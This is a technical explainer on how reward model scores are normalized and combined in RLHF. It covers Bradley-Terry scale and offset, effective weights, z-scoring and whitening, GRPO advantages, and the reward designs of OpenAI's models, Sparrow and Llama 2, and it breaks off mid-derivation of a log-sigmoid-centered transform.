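# Normalizing reward model scores before combining them in reinforcement learning from human feedback

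## Why raw reward scores cannot simply be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a number to a prompt and response. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

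Reward models are trained on preferences because politeness or harmlessness seldom comes down to one correct response, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this second point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares Lambert's title. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking recent sources. The annotator prefers the longer answer. The reward model's training data records only that preference and gives neither answer a score.

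Developers usually want several qualities at once, for instance helpfulness and harmlessness. A common arrangement gives each quality its own reward model and adds the scores with weights:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_i$ the raw score from reward model $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Whether weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give both qualities equal influence depends on the units of the raw scores. Each reward model gets its units from its own separate training, and nothing in that training makes them match the other model's.

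### What Bradley-Terry training fixes

Most reward models rest on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It suits games such as chess, where each player has a fixed ability but any single game is partly a matter of luck. RLHF took it over in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, motivated it as a special case of the Luce-Shepard rule, an older account of how people choose among options. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt, the model sets

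$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the network whose scores make the annotators' recorded choices most probable, by maximizing the sum of $\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all comparisons.

Now take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score. The difference inside the logistic function becomes

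$$[r(x,y^+)+c(x)]-[r(x,y^-)+c(x)]=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

and the likelihood does not move. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as a formal proposition. The freedom is larger than it may look at first, because $c(x)$ can be a different number for every prompt. One could add 100 to both answers about the South African president and subtract 7 from both answers to a request for a recipe, and the new reward model would fit the data exactly as well as the old one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, draw the practical warning: a difference between two scores has a reading as log-odds, and a single score has none. A response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be any better than a response that scores 1 on another.

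Lambert describes the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. In his example implementation, that layer includes a bias, a constant added to every score. The bias cancels when the loss subtracts one score from another, so it receives no gradient and, without weight decay, keeps its random initial value.

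*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, in the classical setting of a fixed list of items, comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant, provided that chains of comparisons connect every item to every other. Comparisons could in principle connect different prompts in this way, but RLHF annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. If the dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with a program, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The network still scores both because its parameters are shared across prompts, and the offset between the scores may not look random, but it isn't based on human judgement.

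Multiplying every score by a constant $k>0$ preserves the ranking of responses, so the reward model picks the preferred answer just as often, but its predicted probabilities change from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between two responses' scores. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose answer A. If A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73% will choose it, which matches the observed split almost exactly. Doubling the scores widens the gap to 2 and raises the prediction to 88%, which makes the observed split about 4,300 times less probable.

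The Bradley-Terry likelihood determines the unit of reward scores, since each additional point of difference between two responses multiplies the odds that an annotator picks the higher-scoring one by $e\approx 2.72$. It doesn't determine their zero, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the likelihood. People who work with reward models often describe the scores as "defined up to shift and scale", but that is true of the rankings, which stay the same under any shift or positive rescaling, and not of the Bradley-Terry scores themselves.

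Preference data cannot determine the scale of the underlying quality that reward scores are meant to reflect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a derivation that makes the role of noise explicit. Suppose two responses differ in quality by $\mu$, and an annotator's impression of the difference follows a logistic distribution centered at $\mu$ with scale $s$. The annotator then picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\mu/s)$. Bradley-Terry training sets $s=1$, so whatever the true $s$ is, the fitted gap estimates $\mu/s$, which is the quality difference in units of the annotators' own noise. Multiplying the quality and the noise by the same number changes nothing observable.

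Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have long known this. According to SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, multiplying utilities by a constant does not change choice probabilities. These utilities include the random part, so this does not contradict the example of the 100 annotators. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that choice data identify only the product of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so analysts set the scale to 1 by convention. He cautions that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it.

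Suppose annotators pick the better answer in a typical pair 90% of the time when judging helpfulness for one reward model, and 65% of the time when judging harmlessness for another. The typical gaps in fitted scores are then about $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ and $\ln(65/35)\approx 0.6$, so the helpfulness scores spread out about three and a half times as far. The responses may really differ more in helpfulness, or the harmlessness guidelines may have been vague, or the annotators may have been tired. A developer cannot tell which from the scores alone, and adding the scores lets annotation quality partly determine how much weight each model gets.

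Noise varies within a single dataset as well. In his preliminary notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) observes that common practice sets the variability of the evaluation to 1 for every response, although some kinds of question are harder to judge than others. He compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, and suggests that a learned variance term might help. So even within one reward model, a point of reward can represent different amounts of quality on coding and medical prompts.

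Training also affects the scale of the scores. In the 73-to-27 example, the likelihood peaked at a finite gap because the annotators disagreed. But in RLHF data, many pairs have only one label. Sun notes that, unlike in chess, the number of "players" is comparable to the number of games, because every prompt and response counts as a player. If a network is flexible enough to rank all its training pairs correctly, every increase in $k$ raises the likelihood, so there is no best scale. The scores are then limited by the learning rate, the regularization and when training stops. According to Lambert, most practitioners stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A longer run on the same comparisons could produce a larger scale.

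A shared formula for the unit does not make scores comparable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses chess-style ratings for trained model checkpoints, with a divisor of $400/\ln 10\approx 174$, so that 400 points always stand for odds of ten to one. Each evaluator and each set of contestants has a separate fit with its own reference rating at zero. The paper cautions that one cannot simply subtract ratings across these fits, and that equal numbers from two evaluators do not mean equal preferences.

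Scale and noise are also hard to separate when the weights are unknown. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer from a user's pairwise choices how much that user cares about each of up to 29 reward dimensions. In their likelihood, the weights are always divided by a temperature, which represents how noisy the user's choices are. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves the likelihood unchanged, so they require the weights to sum to 1 to separate the two.

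### What the weights do in training

A language model that maximizes $R$ without restraint tends to drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. With $\pi$ for the model in training (the "policy") and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective that Liu and colleagues present is

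$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}R(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Wang and colleagues use as their starting point. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective for that prompt into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The part with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself: the starting model, with the probability of each response multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and then renormalized.

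Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$. These factors cancel, so the arbitrary offset left by Bradley-Terry training does not affect the optimum. Multiplying the whole of $R$ by $k$ makes the exponent $kR/\beta$, which is equivalent to changing the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$. The policy moves further from its starting point if $k > 1$, or less far if $0 < k < 1$, but the balance between the rewards is unchanged. Multiplying only $r_2$ by $k$, however, does change the balance, because the effective weight on $r_2$ becomes $kw_2$ even if the configuration file still lists $w_2$.

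For two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,\big[r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_0)\big]\Big)$$

If the scores are well-fitted Bradley-Terry scores, the exponential of each difference is the odds that annotators prefer $y_1$ on that quality. A raw sum therefore multiplies the model's starting odds by the annotators' odds for each quality, with each of the annotators' odds raised to the power $w_i/\beta$. But this is rarely what the person who chose the weights intended.

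Suppose $w_1=w_2=\beta=1$, and annotators prefer $y_1$ for helpfulness by 9 to 1 but $y_0$ for harmlessness by 65 to 35. Training multiplies the odds of $y_1$ by $9\div1.86\approx4.8$. Now suppose the harmlessness team gets better guidelines, and the only effect is to reduce label noise, so that its annotators prefer $y_0$ by 9 to 1. The factor falls to 1, even though the responses and weights are the same.

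The cancellation of $c(x)$ is a property of the exact optimum, so large offsets can still impair an algorithm that takes a limited number of steps if it does not remove them well. The cancellation also fails if a developer applies a non-linear function to the raw scores before adding them, because the result then depends on the arbitrary offset. Wang and colleagues point this out, and they therefore apply their log-sigmoid transformation to the score relative to a reference answer.

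### Two measures of how much a reward counts

Suppose a developer subtracts a number $m_i$ from each raw score, divides by a number $s_i$ and then applies the weight $w_i$. The subtraction drops out of every comparison within a prompt. What remains is the *coefficient on the raw score*, the number that multiplies $r_i$ in the combined reward after all the rescaling:

$$a_i=\frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

The ratio of two of these coefficients determines how many raw points on one reward offset one point on the other. If $a_2/a_1=4$, a response that gains one raw point on reward 2 can lose up to four on reward 1 without lowering its total.

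Coefficients set the exchange rate between rewards, but they don't determine how much each reward affects the ranking of responses. If all the responses to a prompt receive the same score on a reward, that reward has no effect on their ranking, however large its coefficient. Specialists in educational testing encountered this problem long before RLHF. *Nominal and effective weights of composite accountability ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024), a study of Colorado's school ratings, uses the term nominal weights for the weights that the designer of a weighted sum intends and effective weights for what each component actually contributes. An article from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado Boulder gives an extreme example. A district bases half of each teacher's rating on classroom observation and half on a "value-added" score, but every teacher receives the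 same observation score. The value-added score has a nominal weight of 50% but an effective weight of 100%, because it accounts for all the differences between teachers' ratings.

For rewards, the comparison that matters is between responses to the same prompt. The *within-prompt spread* $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of raw reward $i$ over different responses to one prompt. The *share of influence* of that reward is the part of the within-prompt variance of $R$ that it accounts for:

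$$\text{share}_i=\frac{a_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Without rescaling, $a_i = w_i$. The shares always add up to 1 because the terms $a_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,R)$ add up to $\mathrm{Var}(R)$. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each share is $a_i^2\sigma_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2\sigma_j^2$.

Adding reward scores with equal weights can give them unequal influence on the total. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness scores are uncorrelated and have within-prompt standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5. Their variances are 4 and 0.25, so with equal weights helpfulness accounts for 94% of the total variance and harmlessness for 6%. Using variance turns the 4 to 1 ratio of standard deviations into 16 to 1. Comparing standard deviations directly gives a split of 80% to 20%, which is still unequal.

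Dividing each reward by its own spread brings the shares to 50% each. It also multiplies the helpfulness weight by 0.5 and the harmlessness weight by 2, so one raw point of harmlessness now offsets four raw points of helpfulness instead of one. If both scores came from Bradley-Terry training, the harmlessness annotators' log-odds now count four times as heavily as the helpfulness annotators'. A developer may want that, but it is a decision about how to trade one quality against the other, and it is not visible in the stated weights.

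The spreads usually change during training. Suppose the model learns to avoid harmful answers, and the harmlessness spread falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the helpfulness spread stays at 2.0. If the developer keeps the original divisors, the coefficients stay at 0.5 times the weight for helpfulness and 2 times the weight for harmlessness, but the share of harmlessness drops from 50% to about 4%. If the developer divides by the new spreads instead, the shares return to 50% each, but the coefficient on harmlessness rises to 10 times its weight and the exchange rate moves from 1:4 to 1:20. When the spreads change relative to each other, a linear rescaling can keep either the exchange rate or the shares fixed, but not both.

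Shares are harder to interpret when the rewards are correlated. The same two rewards, at equal weights and with no division, might have a correlation of −0.5 if more detailed answers were both more helpful and riskier. The variance of the total would then be 3.25, and the formula would give helpfulness a share of 108% and harmlessness a share of −8%. The negative share means that responses with a higher total tend to be *less* harmless, even though harmlessness has a positive weight. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a composite has an unambiguous definition if and only if the components are uncorrelated. With correlated rewards, the covariance share is therefore one of several reasonable ways to divide the variance.

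### Ways of rescaling a score

The table shows what the common transforms do to raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 for four responses to a prompt.

| Transform | What it does | 1, 2, 3, 10 become |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | Subtracts a mean or another reference value (here the mean) | −3, −2, −1, 6 |
| Z-scoring | Subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| Whitening, strict sense | Applies a matrix to several centered rewards so that they come out uncorrelated, each with variance 1 | Needs at least two rewards |
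| Whitening, loose sense | Z-scores a single reward; frequent usage in RLHF writing | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| Min-max scaling | Subtracts the minimum and divides by the range | 0, 0.11, 0.22, 1 |
| Rank transform | Replaces each score by its position in the order | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Quantile transform | Replaces each score by the fraction of other responses it beats | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |

Centering does not change any coefficient. Z-scoring and min-max scaling each divide by a single number, so they change the coefficient but keep the relative distances between responses. Min-max scaling takes that number from the two most extreme scores, so one unusual response can squeeze all the others together, as the 10 does here. Strict whitening mixes the rewards, so the coefficient on raw helpfulness also depends on the weight for harmlessness. Any rotation of a whitened set of rewards is also white,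 so a developer has to choose one. Ranks and quantiles have no fixed coefficient, because a one-point improvement may move a response past three others or none, and its value depends on the other scores.

None of these names specifies which scores are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. They may be the scores of the responses to one prompt, of all responses in the current training batch, or of a sample that the developer measures once before training, keeping the resulting statistics fixed. Shen and colleagues z-score each reward because the scales differ, and they estimate the mean and standard deviation on a separate split of the data.

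The choice of standard deviation matters because one computed across many prompts mixes variation within prompts with variation between them. Suppose the uncorrelated rewards from the earlier example, with within-prompt spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, also have average scores that vary from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2. Variances add, so the standard deviations over the whole dataset are 2.5 and 1.3. Z-scoring with those figures leaves within-prompt spreads of 0.80 and 0.38. Helpfulness then accounts for 81% of the combined within-prompt variance and harmlessness for 19%, which is closer to equal than the original 94% and 6% but still far from it. The variation between prompts also includes $c(x)$, the arbitrary offset that the comparisons never constrained. This offset cancels out of the optimum when the scores are left alone, but dividing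 by the dataset-wide standard deviation makes the coefficients depend on it.

### The advantage in PPO and GRPO

The reinforcement learning algorithms used in RLHF add another rescaling. They sample a response, compute its *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than some baseline, and multiply the gradient of the response's log-probability by the advantage. This update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

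Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the long-standing choice for RLHF, takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the reward. In the simplest form, the advantage is $A=R(x,y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the prediction for the prompt. The per-prompt offset $c(x)$ therefore cancels only to the extent that the network has learned it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no such network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and z-scores their rewards within the group:

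$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If the four scores in the table were combined rewards, the z-scored row would be their GRPO advantages. Subtracting the group mean removes $c(x)$ exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of $R$, so multiplying all the rewards by the same number no longer effectively changes $\beta$ when the KL penalty is outside the advantage, as in the original algorithm.

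GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change the balance between the rewards, because it acts on their total. With spreads of 2.0 and 0.5 and weights of 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 2.06, and GRPO divides both coefficients by that number. A one-point gain in one reward still offsets a one-point loss in the other, and harmlessness still has 6% of the influence. To change that, a developer has to alter the weights or rescale the rewards before adding them.

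## Early practice: fixed offsets and whitening in OpenAI's models, Sparrow and Llama 2

OpenAI's early RLHF systems for language models trained against a single learned reward, so normalization could not change the weight of one score against another. It changed only the reward's zero point and, in one case, its size relative to the KL penalty. DeepMind's Sparrow in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 each used two kinds of score, so normalization also affected how much each kind counted.

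### OpenAI's fixed offsets

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a chosen style and to summarize articles. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then shifted and rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses sampled from the starting model for the task's prompts.

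They did this to keep the scale consistent across training. In one version of the method, labelers kept comparing new outputs while the language model trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining began with a new random final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The offset and scale could therefore jump from one reward model to the next, and a fixed β would have had a different effect each time. For example, the raw scores might have a standard deviation of 0.8 under an early reward model and 1.6 under a later one. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response one standard deviation above another by $e^{1.6}\approx5$ under the early model and by $e^{3.2}\approx25$ under the later one. After normalization the factor is $e^{2}\approx7.4$ under both, but a point of reward no longer stands for a fixed amount of log-odds.

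A year later the same group dropped the division and kept only the shift. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and set the reward model's zero at the mean score of the dataset's reference summaries, which the posters had written themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They added a bias to the reward model so that answers written by their labelers had a mean score of 0, and explained that adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss. InstructGPT had only one reward model, and the team prioritized helpfulness during training, so any trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness came from the labelers' choices and not from weights.

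An offset like this makes the scores easier to read. If a model's summaries average +0.8, they score 0.8 points above the human-written ones on average. This comparison is sound as long as both averages cover the same posts, because each post's arbitrary offset $c(x)$ appears in both and cancels. A single summary's score is less informative, because a summary at +0.8 may still be worse than the reference for its own post if that reference scores +2.

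Centering can also steady the value estimates in PPO. Suppose the reward model's scores cluster around 7 and the value network starts out predicting 0. Every response, good or bad, then gets an advantage of about +7, so the algorithm makes every response it samples more likely. These effects cancel on average over many samples, but in a finite batch they add noise until the value network learns to predict about 7. Subtracting 7 from the scores beforehand avoids the problem.

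In OpenAI's systems this benefit was probably small, because Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started the value network as a copy of the reward model. The copy has the same offset as the original, so the offset cancels from the start when the prediction is subtracted from the reward. The copy can still make errors that a constant offset can't correct. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 summarization work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and reported a reward model's output at each token of one summary. The output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last, and only the last counts as the reward. A value network copied from that reward model would begin by predicting −4.87 for a summary that earns 0.65. A global offset shifts both numbers equally, so the value network would still have to learn the 5.5-point difference.

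An offset also can't change the optimum, because a constant cancels there just as $c(x)$ does. This cancellation requires every response to get its reward from the same model. Say a developer gives a flat −1 to any answer that runs past the length limit. If the reward model's scores are centered on 0, a cut-off answer is worse than average, but if they are centered on −5, it is better than nearly every other answer, and the language model learns to run past the limit. An offset therefore matters whenever a score is compared with a fixed number or with a score from another model, and Llama 2's reward involved both comparisons.

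### Sparrow: z-scoring two kinds of score

Sparrow was a dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wanted it to give answers people preferred and to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. The preference models produced Bradley-Terry scores, which can be any real number, while the rule model produced probabilities between 0 and 1.

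The preference models' training loss already gave their scores an approximate zero point. It penalised the squared sum of the scores in each comparison, which draws their average towards zero. Unlike OpenAI's bias, this penalty acts on each prompt separately, so it also restrains $c(x)$. Raters could also mark every answer in a comparison as bad, in which case the loss treated an imaginary answer with a score of 0 as the winner.

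Because the output ranges differed, the team z-scored the preference and rule rewards with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them. With $\tilde r$ for a z-scored reward, $n$ for the number of rules and $T$ for the length of the answer in tokens, the reward was

$$R=\tilde r_{\text{pref}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_{\text{rule},i}-\lambda T-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\text{badly formatted}]$$

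Here $\lambda$ is a small penalty per token and $\gamma$ is a large penalty. Glaese and colleagues write the z-scoring as "whiten", but it standardizes each reward separately and does not remove any correlation between the rewards.

Whether the sum is as evenly balanced as it looks depends on whether the team z-scored the rule scores before or after averaging them. The formula z-scores each rule and then takes the mean, but the accompanying description could also mean the reverse order. If the 23 rule scores are uncorrelated with one another, the mean of their z-scores has a variance of only 1/23. If they are also uncorrelated with preference, the rules together account for 4% of the sum's variance and preference for 96%. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of rules, their share rises to about 25%. Averaging first would give them 50% whatever the correlations.

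Z-scoring each rule separately also makes the penalty for a violation depend on how rare it is. In the dialogues behind the rule model, raters reported violations in 41% of their ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or emotions and in 9% of those for the rule against threats. If the classifier returned only 0 or 1 at those rates, the standard deviations would be 0.49 and 0.29, so the penalty for a threat would be 1.7 times the penalty for claiming to have feelings. If training cut threats to 1% of answers while the other rate stayed the same, the ratio would grow to about 5. A developer may well want a larger penalty for threats, but this difference comes from how often threats occur, not from a judgement about how serious they are.

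When Sparrow answered users, it could also generate eight candidates and show the one with the highest score. For this ranking the team multiplied the two kinds of score:

$$R_{\text{rerank}}=\sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}}-\bar r_{\text{pref}}\big)\times\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set and $p_i$ is the probability that the answer follows rule $i$. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, but they do not affect the reward equally. An answer that almost certainly breaks one of 23 rules ($p=0.01$) and follows the other 22 still has a geometric mean of 0.82. It therefore beats a fully compliant answer with an average preference score if its preference score is more than 0.45 points above the average.

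### Llama 2: choosing a score and whitening the result

Meta's team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward that picks one of the two scores for each response and never adds them:

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y)&\text{if }x\text{ has a safety tag or }R_s(x,y)<0.15\\R_h(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

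$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

$R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores after a logistic function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The team had tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. The table shows three invented responses at each step before the KL penalty, as if they made up a whole batch.

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Chosen score | Logit | Whitened |
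|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 (safety) | 2.20 | 1.14 |
| Untagged | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 (helpfulness) | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Untagged | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 (safety) | −2.20 | −1.29 |

A fixed threshold needs a score with a meaningful zero, which pairwise comparisons alone do not provide. Meta's annotators had also labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and the safety model was trained with an additional loss to distinguish them. With a cutoff of 0.5, the additional loss raised the share of unsafe responses that the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%. The lower cutoff of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, so about 11 in 100 flagged responses were safe, and about 45 in 100 unsafe responses were not flagged. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that was not flagged would get its reward from the helpfulness model alone.

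The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, so it recovers the raw score. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99, for example, correspond to raw scores of 3.89 and 4.60. These raw scores are not pure log-odds, because Meta's team added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin requires a wider gap between two answers' scores when annotators had called one significantly better, and the team tried margins of up to 3 points. According to *Llama 2*, the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, and algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

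*Llama 2* uses the term "whiten" without defining it. Huang and colleagues document a function of the same name in OpenAI's code that subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and can add the mean back. Llama 2's step cannot be whitening in the strict sense, because each response has only a single score by this stage. PPO generated one response per prompt, so the mean and standard deviation had to come from responses to different prompts.

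Choosing between the models replaces weighting them. Only the safety score counts on a tagged prompt, and only the helpfulness score counts on an untagged prompt where every response clears the safety threshold. Training compares scores from the two models with each other only when some responses to an untagged prompt have safety scores below 0.15 and others do not. Suppose response A has a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.10, while response B has a safety score of 0.14. A gets the logit of its helpfulness score, −2.20, and B gets the logit of its safety score, −1.82, so training favors the less safe response. This can happen whenever a helpfulness score falls below the safety threshold, and how often it does depends on the arbitrary offset in the helpfulness model's scores. Meta's team compared both models' scores with quality ratings on a seven-point scale and found them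 well calibrated overall, which is some reassurance about each model separately but does not align the two scales.

### What pooling does to the exchange rate

Whitening after choosing between the safety and helpfulness scores divides both models' scores by the same number, so a raw point of safety keeps the same value relative to a raw point of helpfulness. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows three batches with pooled statistics and, for comparison, the results of separate z-scoring.

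| Batch | Pooled standard deviation | Coefficient on raw helpfulness / safety | Spread after whitening, helpfulness / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half scored by each model, equal means | 1.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 1.37 / 0.34 |
| Half scored by each, safety mean 3 points higher | 2.09 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.24 |
| 90% scored by safety, equal means | 0.79 | 1.26 / 1.26 | 2.53 / 0.63 |
| Each model z-scored separately | none | 0.50 / 2.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

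In all three pooled batches, the helpfulness scores remain four times as spread out as the safety scores. Most responses get only one of the two scores, so this difference rarely affects which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. But the wider spread tends to give helpfulness prompts larger advantages, while the same KL penalty holds the model closer to its starting point on safety prompts.

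The coefficients also change for reasons unrelated to quality. A 3-point difference between the two means could come entirely from arbitrary offsets, yet it widens the pooled distribution and cuts both coefficients by 30%. This has the same effect on the optimum as raising β by about 43%. A larger share of safety prompts in the batch raises the coefficients. Going from 50% to 90% nearly doubles the coefficient on helpfulness, even though the helpfulness model and β are unchanged.

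Meta's team said it whitened the scores in *Llama 2* to increase stability and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. The team set β to 0.01 for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models and to 0.005 for the 34 and 70 billion parameter models. With β at 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.69, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{69}$ for each additional raw point. No real run gets near that optimum. Meta's runs lasted between 200 and 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the length of training probably limited the drift more than the penalty did.

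### Removal tests and later practice

These papers offer little evidence that normalization helped. Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. each describe the step in a sentence, without an accompanying comparison. *Llama 2* calls whitening important but presents no results without it alongside that claim. Glaese et al. did test parts of Sparrow's reward. Training on preference scores alone made people prefer the answers more often but increased rule violations, and adding the rule rewards reduced violations. The rule rewards evidently had some influence after z-scoring, but the experiment did not compare this with summing the raw scores.

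*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training followed similar patterns with and without dividing the reward by its standard deviation, contrary to an earlier result by Engstrom. The experiment scaled only one reward, so its result does not apply to how two rewards behave in a sum.

Most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF nevertheless z-score the reward of each new response before passing it to the algorithm, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). The paper's own method scores responses segment by segment. A single mean fits these scores badly because opening segments are often greetings and tend to get lower rewards, so the normalizers depend on a segment's position in the response. Some current systems still use Ziegler's approach of measuring the statistics once and then freezing them.

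Later algorithms differ on whether to normalize before or after subtracting the KL penalty. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the penalty first and then z-scores the resulting advantages over the whole batch, typically 1,024 or more. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 and β is 0.01. In Llama 2's order, which normalizes first, one unit of KL offsets 0.02 raw points of reward, and this amount doubles if the reward model's scores all double. In *REINFORCE++*, the division scales reward and penalty alike, so one unit of KL always offsets 0.01 raw points. Doubling the reward model's scores therefore halves the penalty's strength relative to the reward, which is the problem that Ziegler and colleagues had normalized their scores to avoid.

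## Helpfulness and harmlessness measured against a reference answer

OpenAI's offsets gave every prompt the same zero point, although Bradley-Terry training leaves an unknown constant $c(x)$ that differs from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google, set a separate zero point for each prompt at the score of a reference answer. They subtract this reference score from each new response's score and apply a log-sigmoid function to the difference. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. They then add the transformed rewards without weights.

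### Deriving the transformation

The derivation starts from the responses that a developer wants. Let $G=1$ mean that a response is good in some respect. One could get good responses from the starting model $\pi_0$ by generating many, asking a judge about each, and keeping only those that pass. By Bayes' rule, the responses that remain follow

$$p(y\mid x,G=1)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y)$$

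Wang's team raises the last factor to the power $1/\beta$, which controls how strongly the selection favors good responses. Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the optimum $\pi_0\exp(u/\beta)$, up to normalization. The two distributions coincide if

$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y)$$

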